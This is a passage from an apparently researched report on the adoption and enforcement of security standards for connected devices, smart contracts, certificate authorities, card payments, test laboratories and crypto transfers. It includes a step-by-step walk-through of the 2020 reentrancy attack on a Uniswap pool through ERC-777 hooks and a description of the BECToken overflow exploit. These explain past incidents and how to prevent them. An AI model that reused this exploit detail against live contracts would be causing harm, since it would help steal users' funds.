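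### Product checks when the law began

Almost all the manufacturers in the DSIT survey expected to comply in time. In the first days of the law, the testing company SafeShark checked 124 connected products on sale and found that 92 (74%) did not comply. Advanced Television's *Huge non-compliant rates in connected devices* (2024) reports that only 41% of the manufacturers' websites explained how to report a flaw, and only a quarter of the product websites gave a support date in the required form.

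SafeShark sells product testing, so it gains from a high failure rate that worries manufacturers. The article does not explain how SafeShark chose the products. SafeShark checked all 124 within 24 hours, so it probably read websites and documents and did not try to break into the devices. Its figures are still plausible, because its 41% for flaw reporting falls between the 26% that DSIT's researchers had found a little earlier and the 73% that Copper Horse found in British shops later that year.

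A device can also pass a check of its paperwork and still be easy to hack. DSIT cites a 2022 study for the consumer group Which? where ethical hackers broke into dozens of test devices, including a smart doorbell and a baby monitor. Trying to hack a device reveals more about its security than reading its maker's website, but it is expensive, so testers try far fewer products than Copper Horse covers.

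### Default passwords in support pages and new devices

Mirai spread through factory passwords, so a good test of the standard would be whether new devices still have them. One way to check is to read what manufacturers tell owners. *Easier Said Than Done* (2023) describes a search of manufacturers' websites that found the term "default password" for only four devices. Other sources, such as YouTube videos, had information on default passwords for ten. Some of the passwords mentioned were for the owner's Wi-Fi router, not the device.

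These low figures are weak evidence that default passwords were rare. A support page may omit the password because the device has none, because each unit has its own, or because the manufacturer built in a shared one and never told the owner. The last case is the most dangerous, and a search of support pages will always miss it.

van Harten, Hernández Gañán and colleagues (2026), in *Am I Just Dumb?*, examined the devices themselves. In January 2025 they chose six from Amazon's best-seller lists, including a camera, a printer and a smart speaker. They found no password that was shared between units. The printer had a factory-set PIN, but it was unique to each unit and printed on a label inside. An optional local account on the camera was off by default, so there was no password to change.

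This is encouraging, and it is what we would expect if the rule against universal passwords were working. But results from six best sellers don't show how unbranded cameras would do, and the researchers note that they may have missed a password.

In the same study, researchers asked 28 people to change the default password on some of these devices, for a total of 84 attempts. In 50 of them, the participant reached the password for an online account with the manufacturer instead, and in 49 of those the participant believed they had followed the advice. Once manufacturers stop shipping shared passwords, telling owners to change them may only create confusion.

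### National labels in Singapore, Finland and Germany

Several governments offer a voluntary label for devices that meet rules based on or similar to EN 303 645. Buyers preferred labelled products when making hypothetical purchases, which is a reason to compare how widely manufacturers have adopted the labels.

Singapore has published the highest count of labelled products. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers (Factsheet)* (2026) reports that 870 products had earned the country's cybersecurity label by mid-February 2026, a little over five years after its launch. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's public list, *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT*, had 516 entries at about the same time. Labels last three years, so many of the 870 may have expired.

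Singapore's label is also partly mandatory. Every home router sold there must meet at least Level 1, the lowest, and the government plans to raise the minimum to Level 2 by the end of 2027. The newest entries on the list in February were routers, which suggests that the legal requirement accounts for a good part of the uptake.

Finland's label began in 2019 and was the first in Europe to require devices to pass tests, according to *Finland becomes the first European country to certify safe smart devices* by Traficom, the national transport and communications agency. Uptake was slow at first. Electronic Specifier's *The new cyber security label* gives an early count of nine products, three of them smartwatches. From spring 2021 Traficom let commercial firms inspect products because it wanted many more of them to have the label.

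Germany's IT security label relies on the maker's own declaration. The BSI, the federal cybersecurity agency, issues the label and may then test the product, at random or when it has a reason to. FIM Portal's *IT-Sicherheitskennzeichen Erteilung* explains that the label normally expires after two years and that the agency can withdraw it if a maker does not fix a flaw. Euro Security's *Transparent security and reliability* reports that the camera company Axis has labels for more than 160 products. The number of labeled products in Germany could therefore be large even if few companies took part.

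These counts don't show uptake as a share of the market, because nobody knows how many products are on sale. DSIT's researchers found 1,024 in Britain alone and did not claim to have found them all. The counts also overlap, because Singapore recognises the Finnish, German, South Korean and Japanese labels and the British rules, according to the Chinese research institute CAICT. Singapore measures success by the number of labelled products, their movement to higher levels and public awareness, according to Cybersecurity Magazine.

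A label's reliability also depends on the checks behind it. The consultancy cetome, which advises manufacturers on device security, looked for disclosure policies on a range of products between July 2023 and January 2024. cetome's *VDP accessibility and usability in consumer IoT* reports finding none for the labelled products of Finnish manufacturers, although EN 303 645 requires one. The watchmaker Polar had declared a public policy to Traficom, but cetome found only an email address on a support page, with no timetable for replies. It asked Polar and Traficom about this in November 2023 and had received no answer by publication.

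### Whether a published policy means that flaws get fixed

A maker with no contact for security reports can miss a serious flaw. In 2024 Consumer Reports found several serious flaws in a video doorbell made by the Chinese company Eken. Consumer Reports could not find a security contact, so it wrote to the general support addresses and heard nothing until it published an article about the flaws. Eken said the emails must have gone to its junk folder, and eventually fixed the flaws.

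But a maker can publish a policy that doesn't work. Casio's new page in 2024 passed both parts of Copper Horse's test, yet nobody outside the company could open its reporting form because Casio had set the permissions wrongly. Tefal printed the address of its policy in product manuals, but the link was dead by 2025. The watchmaker Citizen's policy covered a phone app but not the watch. cetome found other companies that accepted reports about their websites but not their products, and some that required an account to report a flaw.

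Copper Horse removes makers from its count when it finds a dead link, as it did with Tefal, but it doesn't send in reports to see how makers respond. Its researchers treat a missing policy as a warning sign about a company's security. Having a policy is much weaker evidence of good security. Hangzhou XiongMai Technology, whose components were in many of the cameras that Mirai hijacked in 2016, now passes the two-part test. The company may have improved a great deal since then, but its policy alone can't show that.

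The best evidence on how companies handle flaw reports after receiving them comes from HackerOne, which manages such reports for other companies and publishes how quickly its clients respond. During the 2025 research, the exercise-bike maker Peloton met HackerOne's recommended response times for 11% of reports, and the barbecue maker Weber for 33%. Both companies pass the two-part test. Some of the delays may have been reasonable, since a hardware fault can take months to fix. HackerOne handles reports for only 18 of the 491 makers on Copper Horse's list, so we can't tell how typical these two are.

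Many of the newest policies seem to exist mainly because the law requires them. Panesar and colleagues often found them in the legal section of a website, or only through a search engine, not where security researchers normally look. They have similar worries about a 2025 draft European standard on handling flaws, written to support the Cyber Resilience Act. The draft would let a manufacturer use its ordinary customer service address for security reports, the arrangement that failed at Eken.

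## Public code: which blockchain standards were used

Anyone can download a smart contract's code from the blockchain, which makes it easier to examine from outside than a smart doorbell. Researchers can therefore count every contract that appears to follow a standard, without relying on developer surveys.

By these counts, the standards that Ethereum's developers wrote for themselves are used more than ISO's. Nearly all tokens follow ERC-20, at least in outline. ISO's blockchain committee has published more than a dozen documents, but there is little evidence that anyone implements them.

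### Reading a contract from the outside

Developers usually write contracts in a readable language, and a compiler turns this source code into bytecode, the instructions that the network's computers run. Few developers publish the source code. *DEPOSafe* (2020) reports that, by April 2020, they had done so for 0.36% of more than 25 million contracts.

Researchers can tell which functions a contract has from its bytecode alone. Software that calls a function identifies it by a four-byte code, calculated from the function's name and the types of its inputs. The contract compares the incoming code with those of its own functions, so these codes normally appear in its bytecode. Researchers can search the bytecode for the codes of the functions that a standard requires.

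In *Identification of token contracts on Ethereum*, Di Angelo and Salzer (2021) applied this method to all 28.1 million contracts created up to July 2020. They tested their tool on 81,000 contracts with published source code. Its results differed from the published list of functions in 71 cases, and manual checks showed the tool was right in all of them.

| Standard | What it covers | Contracts with the full set of functions |
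|---|---|---|
| ERC-20 | Interchangeable tokens, such as currencies | 214,528 |
| ERC-721 | Unique tokens, such as collectible items | 6,588 |
| ERC-777 | Interchangeable tokens with extra controls | 312 |
| ERC-1155 | Both kinds in one contract | 125 |

ERC-20 accounts for 97% of the contracts that follow a token standard. Its share of all tokens must be lower, because some tokens follow no standard and are harder to find. Di Angelo and Salzer collected about 15,800 of these to test their methods. If there were no others, about 93% of tokens would follow a standard.

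Later counts are larger. *Token Spammers, Rug Pulls, and SniperBots* (2022) found 389,348 Ethereum contracts with all of ERC-20's required functions, and 98% also had the optional ones. These counts, like a scan of every server address on the internet, give an abandoned or fraudulent token the same weight as one that millions of people use.

### What ISO's blockchain committee has published

In June 2026 ISO listed 14 current documents from its blockchain committee, TC 307, and 22 more in preparation. The published ones mostly describe and define, so they contain little that a product could be tested against. They include a vocabulary, a taxonomy, a reference architecture, an interoperability framework, governance guidelines, and overviews of use cases, privacy and identity systems.

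The published document closest to a security rule covers how custodians, companies that hold crypto assets for others, should manage security. ISO issued it as a technical report, which gives information but sets no requirements. Two drafts that auditors could use more directly were still at the committee stage. One adapts the controls in ISO/IEC 27002, a general information security standard, to blockchain services, and the other gives auditing guidelines.

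According to the news site Ledger Insights, an early business plan for the committee set targets of 2020 for the vocabulary and 2021 for the reference architecture. The committee met the first target and missed the second by a few weeks. The plan also listed documents on legally binding smart contracts and on security risks and vulnerabilities, but neither is on the 2026 list. One risk listed in the plan was that open-source projects might have no interest in formal standards.

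Evidence of use is scarce. The World Economic Forum's *Global Standards Mapping Initiative* (2020) noted that nobody was responsible for monitoring whether anyone implemented blockchain standards. Some writers cite the ISO vocabulary. For example, *International Standardization of Blockchain and Distributed Ledger Technology* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2023) takes its definition of a blockchain from it. But Jia, Xu and colleagues work on standards at a blockchain company, so they are not typical users.

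The committee can reasonably argue that its documents are for a different audience. Governments, banks and manufacturers need to mean the same thing by "blockchain" or "smart contract" when they write laws and agreements. The business plan listed shared terminology and a better fit between technology and law among the benefits. Many of these organisations also run private blockchains, which admit only approved members. Outsiders can't scan these, so a count of public code would miss any use of ISO's documents there.

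Governments have taken an interest. By August 2022 the committee had 42 participating national members and 21 observers. However, helping to write a vocabulary is weaker evidence than using it in a law or a government contract. Jia and colleagues observe that some developing countries have adopted many international standards, but they are describing standards in general.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, published its own definition of a blockchain in 2019, a year before ISO. Under ISO's definition, blockchains are designed to create "final, definitive and immutable" records, while under the ITU's they are "hardened against tampering and revision". The difference could matter in a dispute over a ledger whose operators had reversed a transaction.

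### How a proposal becomes a token standard

Ethereum's developers write their standards in public on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *What is an EIP?* describes the process. An author writes a draft, and an editor adds it to the public collection once the format is right. The author then asks for peer review and, when the text is stable, announces a last call for comments, which typically lasts 14 days. If the comments lead to a change in the requirements, the proposal goes back to review. Otherwise it becomes final.

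Unlike token standards, changes to Ethereum itself also need working versions from the teams that write its software. Ethereum Improvement Proposals advises authors to check that enough people are interested, and says that negative feedback may stop a draft. A token standard can become final and still have almost no users.

*Token Standard* (Vogelsteller and Buterin, 2015), which became ERC-20, was meant to let any application, from wallets to exchanges, reuse any token. ERC-20 requires six functions.

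| Function | What it does |
|---|---|
| `totalSupply` | Gives the total number of tokens |
| `balanceOf` | Gives the number that an address holds |
| `transfer` | Moves the caller's own tokens to another address |
| `approve` | Lets another address spend up to a set number of the caller's tokens |
| `allowance` | Gives the number that the other address may still spend |
| `transferFrom` | Lets the approved address move the owner's tokens, within that limit |

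The last three let people trade through contracts. To sell 100 tokens, an owner calls `approve` to let an exchange's contract spend 100. The exchange then collects them with `transferFrom`, and the allowance falls to zero.

A token must also emit an event, a public log entry, for each transfer and each approval. According to *TokenHook* (2021), wallets and other outside software can use these events to update the balances they display. The token's name, symbol and number of decimal places are optional. The standard lets developers decide how to create tokens and initially distribute them, according to *Detecting Token Systems on Ethereum* (2018).

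No law required ERC-20, but wallets and exchanges made it compulsory in practice, because a developer who ignores it loses customers immediately. A wallet that can call these six functions can handle any token that has them, including new ones. A token with different functions would need special code in every wallet and exchange, and few would bother to write it. Some exchanges also require compliance and may remove tokens that don't comply.

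This pressure is weaker on a token that is too important for exchanges to refuse. ERC-20's `transfer` function is supposed to return a value showing whether the transfer succeeded. USDT, a widely used token tied to the US dollar, does not return one on Ethereum. In an audit of a payment product, Zellic's *Incompatible with nonstandard ERC-20 tokens* warned that the product's strict check for this value would make it fail with USDT. Other auditors publish lists of such exceptions so that developers can work around them.

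### Tokens that do not behave as the standard requires

A token can have the six functions even if they don't work properly. *TokenScope* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2019) tested for this by comparing three things for each transaction: the change in the token's internal record of who owns what, the function the user called, and the event the token emitted. If someone calls `transfer` to move ten tokens, all three should show ten tokens moving.

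Chen and colleagues checked all transactions sent to Ethereum's deployed tokens and found inconsistent behaviour in 3,259,001 of them, involving 7,472 tokens. The main causes included missing functions, missing events and outright flaws, and 50 of the flawed tokens had not been reported before. Ethereum had more than 190,000 ERC-20 tokens by 2020, so the share affected was probably around 4% or a little higher. The method can't detect a fault in a token until somebody triggers it.

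Xia, He and colleagues (2025), in *SymGPT*, used a tool to look for faults in the code of 4,000 randomly sampled token contracts. The contracts were released between September 2023 and July 2024, and 3,400 of them implement ERC-20. The tool found 5,211 violations of ERC-20. All the contracts had published source code, so the sample leaves out developers who keep theirs hidden.

| Fault | Violations | Possible consequence |
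|---|---|---|
| Refuses a transfer of zero tokens, which ERC-20 treats as normal | 3,611 | Other software fails unexpectedly |
| Never reduces an allowance set to the largest possible number | 1,266 | The approved address can take all the owner's tokens |
| Omits or mishandles an event | 172 | Outside software misses the change |
| Lets people send tokens they do not have | 73 | Someone can spend more than they own |
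| Does not check that the caller has permission | 14 | Theft |
| Other faults, such as missing functions | 75 | Mostly failed transactions |

Xia and colleagues count violations rather than faulty contracts. Only two functions in a contract, `transfer` and `transferFrom`, can wrongly refuse a zero transfer, so the 3,611 violations of this kind must come from at least 1,806 contracts. That is more than half of the 3,400 contracts that implement ERC-20, so most new tokens break the standard if it is read strictly.

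Most of these faults do little damage. Refusing an empty transfer is mainly a nuisance. Xia and colleagues rate the unlimited allowances as high-impact, but some may be deliberate, since many developers treat the largest number as a standing permission that saves the owner from approving every trade. These allowances are dangerous if the approved address is malicious, but the owner must first have granted the permission.

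Without those two faults, 334 violations remain, or about one for every ten contracts. *SC-Bench*, a collection of 5,377 Ethereum contracts, contains only 139 violations made by the original programmers, or one for every 39 contracts. The two studies probably counted different things, but together they suggest that serious violations affect a minority of tokens.

A serious departure from ERC-20 can let an attacker create tokens from nothing. *Detecting Standard Violation Errors in Smart Contracts* (2018) describes BECToken, which had an extra function for paying several people at once. The function multiplied the number of recipients by the amount for each, then checked that the sender had enough tokens. Ethereum stores such numbers in a fixed amount of space, and in this contract a total that was too large wrapped round to a small number, as a car's odometer does. An attacker could choose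 an amount so large that the total wrapped round to zero, pass the check and send tokens that didn't exist before. The extra function isn't part of ERC-20, so checking only for the six required functions would have missed the flaw.

Faults in a token can also harm the software that interacts with it. *Known non-standard ERC20 tokens* lists tokens that do not cancel the transaction when a transfer fails. An exchange that checks only whether the transaction went through, and ignores the value the function returned, could credit a customer with a deposit that never arrived.

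Following ERC-20 doesn't show that a token's maker is honest either. *Tracking Counterfeit Cryptocurrency End-to-end* (2020) identified 2,117 counterfeit tokens that imitated 94 of the 100 most popular cryptocurrencies. A counterfeit has to work in ordinary wallets to fool anybody, so its maker has a good reason to follow the standard.

### How ERC-777 helped thieves

A standard can also introduce a new danger. ERC-777 was meant to improve on ERC-20 by giving token holders more control. Holders can register a hook, which is their own code that the token contract runs whenever they send or receive tokens. They could use it to reject unwanted payments, for example. ERC-777 tokens also work with software written for ERC-20, so exchanges could accept them without changes.

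That compatibility caused a problem because developers had written exchanges on the assumption that moving a token would run only the token's own code. A hook lets the sender's code run in the middle of a trade, and that code can call the exchange again before the trade has finished. The attacker who drained The DAO in 2016 had also used this kind of call, known as a reentrant call. In April 2020 an attacker used the hooks of imBTC, an ERC-777 token, to drain a pool on the exchange Uniswap, an incident that Zokyo's *Weird Token List* cites as its example of the danger.

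A Uniswap pool holds two assets and sets its price so that the two amounts, multiplied together, stay the same. Suppose a pool has 100 ether and 100 tokens, which gives 10,000, and ignore fees. Somebody who sells it 100 tokens brings the tokens to 200, so the pool keeps 50 ether and pays out 50. Selling the tokens in two batches of 50 normally makes no difference. The pool pays 33.3 ether for the first batch and 16.7 for the second. With a hook, the two batches go differently:

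1. The attacker offers 50 tokens. The pool calculates that it owes 33.3 ether and pays.
2. The pool calls `transferFrom` to collect the tokens. Before moving them, the token contract runs the attacker's hook.
3. The hook offers the pool another 50 tokens. The pool now has 66.7 ether but still only 100 tokens, because the first batch has not arrived. It pays 22.2 ether when it should pay 16.7.
4. Both batches arrive. The attacker has received 55.6 ether, and the pool has 44.4 ether and 200 tokens.
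5. The attacker buys back the 100 tokens for 44.4 ether, keeps a profit of 11.1 ether and starts again.

The pool could have prevented this by refusing a second call until the first had finished. Programmers had known about reentrant calls since the attack on The DAO, but they could not have learned from ERC-20 that a token transfer could trigger one.

ERC-777 never became popular. The count of 312 contracts dates from July 2020, three months after the theft, but developers had been releasing them in small numbers since early 2019. Fear of theft therefore can't explain most of the low uptake. ERC-20 was already good enough for most purposes, and every wallet supported it.

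Removing such calls altogether would bring back another risk. ERC-721, the standard for unique tokens, has a "safe" transfer function that must call a receiving contract to check that it can handle the token. Without this check, a token accidentally sent to a contract that can't handle it can be stuck there forever. But the check also lets the receiving contract call back.

### Companies that hold customers' crypto assets

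Token standards don't protect the private keys that authorise payments. Exchanges and custodians hold these keys for their customers, and attackers have increasingly targeted the staff and procedures around the keys, according to NIST (2026). North Korean hackers robbed the exchange Bybit this way in February 2025.

The standard these companies use most often is SOC 2, which comes from accounting and was not written for crypto assets. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant reviews a company's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and writes a report. NIST describes SOC 2 as "a common expectation" for exchanges, custodians and infrastructure platforms. Companies seek it largely because business customers ask for it, so its force comes from contracts more than from any regulator.

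More recently, the Blockchain Security Standards Council, an industry group, has published specialist standards for key management, running the computers that maintain a blockchain, and adding new tokens to a service, along with general security and privacy guidelines. Any of these could help a custodian more than an ISO vocabulary, but their uptake is unknown. Companies usually share SOC 2 reports in confidence, and only with customers and prospective customers. The public record shows every token's functions but not who in a company can use its keys.

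One industry standard did find early supporters. Once an anti-money-laundering rule required exchanges to identify the people behind large transfers, three trade associations agreed on a common message format in about five months. Companies needed the format to comply with the rule, and at least four suppliers had committed to it by October 2020.

### The NIST workshop of April 2026

On 16 April 2026 NIST held a public workshop on blockchain technology. In a paper sent out beforehand, NIST asked which approaches had "seen significant industry adoption" and why, where community practices had emerged without formal standards, and what prevented people from adopting standards for security. It planned to publish a report based on the answers.

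The paper also lists relevant work by NIST, ISO, the ITU, the IETF, W3C and several industry groups. SOC 2 is the only security standard on the list with any indication of uptake. Almost ten years after The DAO theft, NIST, the US government's standards agency, still had to ask which security practices people followed, even though there was no shortage of standards. In 2020 the World Economic Forum had counted more than a dozen blockchain security initiatives at just four organisations.

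According to NIST, projects have no consistent vetting process before launch, few experts review the code, and many developers now use AI to write smart contracts without following secure practices. AI-written code may look correct while containing a flaw that lets someone take the money.

Checking code against a standard has become very cheap, though. In Xia and colleagues' tool, a language model reads the standard once and translates its rules into a formal language. An ordinary program then checks each contract for any input that would break a rule. The model's fees for all 4,000 contracts came to $5.49. A variant in which the model judged the contracts itself found 150 of 159 known violations but raised 430 false alarms.

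Xia and colleagues also compared the tool with a human auditing service on 32 contracts. The auditors had found 68 violations, and the tool found those and 70 more. The tool took 17 minutes and the auditors took 128 days, though the auditors' time was measured from the request to the final review and may include waiting. An exchange could easily run such a check on every token before listing it. The check would catch broken ERC rules but miss many other flaws, and it can't detect a stolen key.

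## Enforcement records: who could refuse, fine or exclude

Many device makers published a disclosure policy only because British law required one, and such a law depends on enforcement. Browser makers, card networks, government buyers and product regulators have all had the power to refuse or punish those who broke a security rule. Some have used that power readily and others hardly at all.

### Browser makers and certificate authorities

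Each major browser maker decides which certificate authorities its browser trusts. If it removes one, visitors to any site with a certificate from that authority see a full-page warning, and the site's owner has to get a new certificate elsewhere. No court has to approve the removal. The main rules are the Baseline Requirements, which browser makers and authorities first agreed on in 2011. Browser makers add their own conditions, including regular audits.

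The fastest removal was of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. In summer 2011 an intruder used its systems to issue more than 500 fake certificates, including one for Google's sites. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July and revoked the fakes it found, but did not tell the browser makers. In late August an Iranian Gmail user asked on a Google forum about a warning in Chrome, and within about two days Google, Mozilla and Microsoft announced they would stop trusting DigiNotar. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, found that about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had probably encountered the fake Google certificate. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September. It had passed audits against a European standard for certificate issuers.

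The Dutch government ran many of its services on DigiNotar certificates. Browser makers at first exempted these certificates, but dropped the exemption once the investigation showed they might be unsafe too. Microsoft then held back its update in the Netherlands for some days so that officials could replace the certificates.

Symantec was much harder to remove. In September 2015 Google found that Symantec had issued test certificates for Google's domain without permission. Further problems emerged in early 2017, and Google said that Symantec had failed to supervise partners that had issued at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec called this exaggerated and put the number of faulty certificates at 127. Symantec's certificates accounted for 42% of the certificate checks in Firefox, so removing them immediately would have broken much of the web. Google phased in the removal, and Chrome rejected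 the last of the old certificates in October 2018. Mozilla postponed the final step of its own removal that month because more than 1% of the top million sites still used the old certificates. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, which replaced customers' certificates for free.

Entrust lost its place over a long record of smaller failures. In March 2024 about 26,000 of its certificates were found to lack a required piece of information. The rules gave Entrust five days to revoke them, but it decided not to, arguing that the fault was harmless and that revocation would hurt customers. In June Google announced that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates from that autumn, citing six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve.

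| Authority | What went wrong | From public discovery to cutoff | Cost to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | An intruder issued fake certificates | Days | Immediate replacement |
| Symantec | Poor checks, including by partners | 3 years 1 month | Free replacement, often before expiry |
| Entrust | Repeated rule-breaking and late revocation | About 8 months | A new supplier when the old certificate expired |

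Customers faced less disruption partly because Google changed its method. Chrome kept accepting Entrust certificates dated before a cutoff until they expired, so no site broke overnight. This made it easier to remove an authority for poor conduct before anyone had come to harm. In 2025 Google announced the same treatment for two smaller authorities, Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom and Hungary's Netlock.

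Detection also improved. Chrome caught the fake DigiNotar certificate only because Google had built the details of its own certificates into the browser. Since 2018, Chrome has required authorities to record every new certificate in public logs, which anyone can search for mistakes. Google has a commercial interest in some of these decisions because it runs its own certificate authority. Mozilla, which does not run one, reached the same conclusion about Symantec and Entrust after public discussion.

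### Card networks and the payment card standard

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) sets out how any business that handles card data must protect it. Visa, Mastercard and three other card networks launched it in 2004. The networks have no direct contract with most shops, so they bind the shops' banks, which put the same terms in their own contracts with shops. When a shop breaks the rules, the network charges the bank and the bank collects from the shop. The largest merchants need a yearly assessment, while small ones usually assess themselves with a questionnaire.

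Deadlines and fines had an early effect. In late 2006 Visa announced fines for large American merchants that missed its deadlines, along with $20 million in rewards for banks whose merchants complied. By the end of 2007 more than three-quarters of the largest merchants had shown that they complied.

Companies found it harder to stay compliant. Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, has published the share that met every requirement at an interim check, before they could fix any faults. The share rose from 11% in 2012 to 55% in 2016, fell to 28% in 2019 and recovered to 43% in 2020. Verizon's clients are not a random sample, and the mix changed from year to year. Still, the gap between these figures and Visa's suggests that many companies prepare for the assessment and then let their controls lapse.

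Thieves stole card data from some companies that had recently passed card security assessments. An assessor approved Heartland, a large payment processor, in April 2008, the same year thieves stole details of about 130 million cards from its systems. Target passed in September 2013, two months before thieves began taking 40 million card numbers from its tills. Heartland's chief executive complained that the assessments had given false comfort. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies after the theft, and a senior Visa official said no breached company had turned out to be compliant at the time of its breach. Heartland agreed to pay about $60 million to settle with Visa's card issuers.

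Both sides had reasonable arguments. An assessment covers a sample of systems at one time, and a company can fall out of compliance the following week. But an investigator who arrives after a theft will nearly always find an unpatched machine or unread log, and any such lapse violates the standard. If every breach counts as proof of non-compliance, no breach can disprove the claim that compliant companies don't get breached.

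Verizon's figures have the same problem. Its investigators examined nearly 300 card data breaches between 2010 and 2016 and did not find one company fully compliant when the breach happened. If compliance made no difference, about 30 of those companies should have been compliant, even at the 2012 rate of 11%. This is evidence for the standard, but investigators look harder after a breach than assessors do on a routine visit. A 2011 Ponemon Institute survey found that 64% of compliant organisations had avoided a card data breach for two years, compared with 38% of the others. But the respondents reported on themselves, a security vendor paid for the survey, and well-run companies probably both comply more and lose less data. The standard probably reduces breaches, but this evidence doesn't show by how much.

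The networks got a clearer result by changing who pays for fraud. From October 2015, an American shop without a chip reader generally had to cover the loss when someone paid with a counterfeit copy of a chip card. Visa reported that by March 2019 counterfeit fraud at shops with chip readers had fallen by 87%. The chip stopped the fraud, but liability for fraud gave shops a reason to buy the readers, and the networks did not need an assessor to judge each shop's security.

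### Government buyers

A government can refuse to buy insecure devices without regulating anyone. A 2020 US law bars federal agencies from buying connected devices that would prevent the agency from meeting NIST's security guidelines, unless the agency grants a waiver. To apply the law, an agency needs to know which devices it has, and the White House budget office told agencies to complete an inventory by September 2024.

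Two years later, *Internet of Things* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that only 7 of 22 agencies had fully met the requirements. Fifteen had set up an inventory, 11 were maintaining it, and 10 had recorded all the required details for each device. Agencies blamed technical limits, scarce resources and competing priorities. The budget office had not issued updated guidance for the 2026 fiscal year.

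No agency had reported a waiver. Few had complete inventories, so it is more likely that many weren't checking than that every device they bought was good enough.

### Copied results from a test laboratory

Regulators can also exclude testing laboratories. Most electronic devices that emit radio signals need a test report from a laboratory recognised by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, before they can be sold in the United States. The tests cover matters such as signal strength and interference, but not protection against hackers.

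On 21 July 2026 the FCC began proceedings to withdraw recognition from Shenzhen STS Test Services, a Chinese laboratory. According to the FCC's *Chairman Carr Announces National Security Enforcement Actions* (2026), 40 products had apparently relied on duplicated test reports, often for completely different kinds of product. A pair of wireless earbuds shared a report with a small desktop computer, and a smartphone shared one with a car diagnostic tool. The laboratory admitted submitting falsified reports and blamed this partly on negligence by its engineers and report reviewers. The FCC had begun a similar case against another Chinese laboratory, SLG-CPC, in June.

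All 40 products had received FCC identifiers, so the bodies that check reports and certify products did not catch the copying. Comparing reports across products would have exposed it without retesting any device. The announcement lists the products but reports no action against them.

The FCC has excluded more laboratories because of who owns or controls them than for misconduct. Under rules adopted in May 2025, it has denied or withdrawn recognition of 23 laboratories because of ownership or control by a foreign adversary. In October 2026 it voted to block Chinese laboratories from testing equipment for the American market (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment*). Ownership is easier to prove than fraud, but a ban based on location also removes honest laboratories and does nothing about copied reports from laboratories elsewhere.

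### The US Cyber Trust Mark

Concern about Chinese laboratories also held up the American security label. The Biden administration announced the Cyber Trust Mark in July 2023 as a voluntary label for connected home products, and the FCC's rules took effect in August 2024. Private companies were to run the scheme, led by the testing company UL Solutions. According to Neenan (2026), the FCC paused the scheme in June 2025 over UL's joint venture with a Chinese firm and its testing sites in China. Another administrator, CTIA Certification, withdrew that August, and UL stepped down in December.

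Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser under President Biden, disputed the case against UL, arguing in Nextgov/FCW's *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program* (2026) that the FCC could simply require UL to do the testing outside China. That would have kept the scheme moving and dealt with the risk at the laboratories, but not with worries about the joint venture.

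The FCC (2026) chose the ioXt Alliance as the new lead administrator of its Cyber Trust Mark scheme in April, and conditionally approved two more administrators in August. In October it asked for comments on how to run the scheme and put Commissioner Olivia Trusty in charge. Trusty hopes labelled products will reach shoppers within a year (DiMolfetta, 2026, *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year*). The security controls, testing methods and public register remain unsettled, according to *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*, a note from the law firm Wiley.

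The FCC is now consulting on how to enforce the Cyber Trust Mark, a label that no product yet carries. Under the proposals, makers would have to renew their certification every three years, and baby monitors, home security cameras and children's products might face more frequent checks once on sale. Comments close on 23 December, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026). The FCC declined to protect participants from lawsuits, so a customer whose labelled camera is hacked could cite the label in court. That risk may deter some makers from joining, but lawsuits would also punish false claims without any action by the FCC.

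### The EU's security rules for radio equipment

Most wireless devices sold in the European Union must meet security requirements. In October 2021 the Commission adopted rules under its Radio Equipment Directive that require makers to protect networks, personal data and payments. The Commission delayed the start date from August 2024 to August 2025 because the harmonised standards were not ready. CEN and CENELEC published those standards, the EN 18031 series, in August 2024, and the Commission cited them in January 2025, only six months before the rules applied.

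The citation came with restrictions. For example, a maker whose device lets the user go without a password can't rely on the standard for that feature and must go to an independent assessor. Britain is less strict. InterTradeIreland's *Understanding the UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act* explains that makers there declare their own compliance without an outside test.

Each member state's authorities enforce the directive and can force products off the market. In September 2023 the French radio agency ordered Apple to stop selling the iPhone 12 because it exceeded a limit on absorbed radiation, and Apple issued a software update within weeks. Regulators had used the directive against poor security before the new rules existed. In 2019 Iceland reported a children's smartwatch, the Enox Safe-KID-One, whose server let strangers find and contact the wearer, and the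 EU's alert system listed it for recall.

The newer security rules have a much shorter record. They had applied for 16 months by December 2026, and many national authorities enforce them, so there is no single list of cases to compare with Britain's. The Cyber Resilience Act will replace them in December 2027.

### The crypto transfer rule

In June 2019 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering, extended its "travel rule" from banks to crypto companies. When a customer sends more than $1,000 or €1,000 in crypto assets to a customer of another company, the first company must collect the names of both parties and pass them to the second. This rule led trade associations to agree so quickly on a common message format.

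Companies can only follow the rule properly if their counterparts do too. An exchange in a country that enforces the rule may send a customer's details to a foreign exchange that has no system for receiving them, or may receive a payment without details. It must then refuse the transfer or let it go ahead despite the gap in information, just as Bob had to decide what to do with unsigned mail. FATF calls this the "sunrise issue" because the rule comes into force at different times in different countries.

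FATF's surveys show that enforcement lags behind legislation. In 2024, 65 of the 94 countries that answered had passed a law to apply the rule, but only 17 of those 65 had issued findings, taken enforcement action or done other supervisory work focused on it. By 2025, 85 of 117 had passed such a law.

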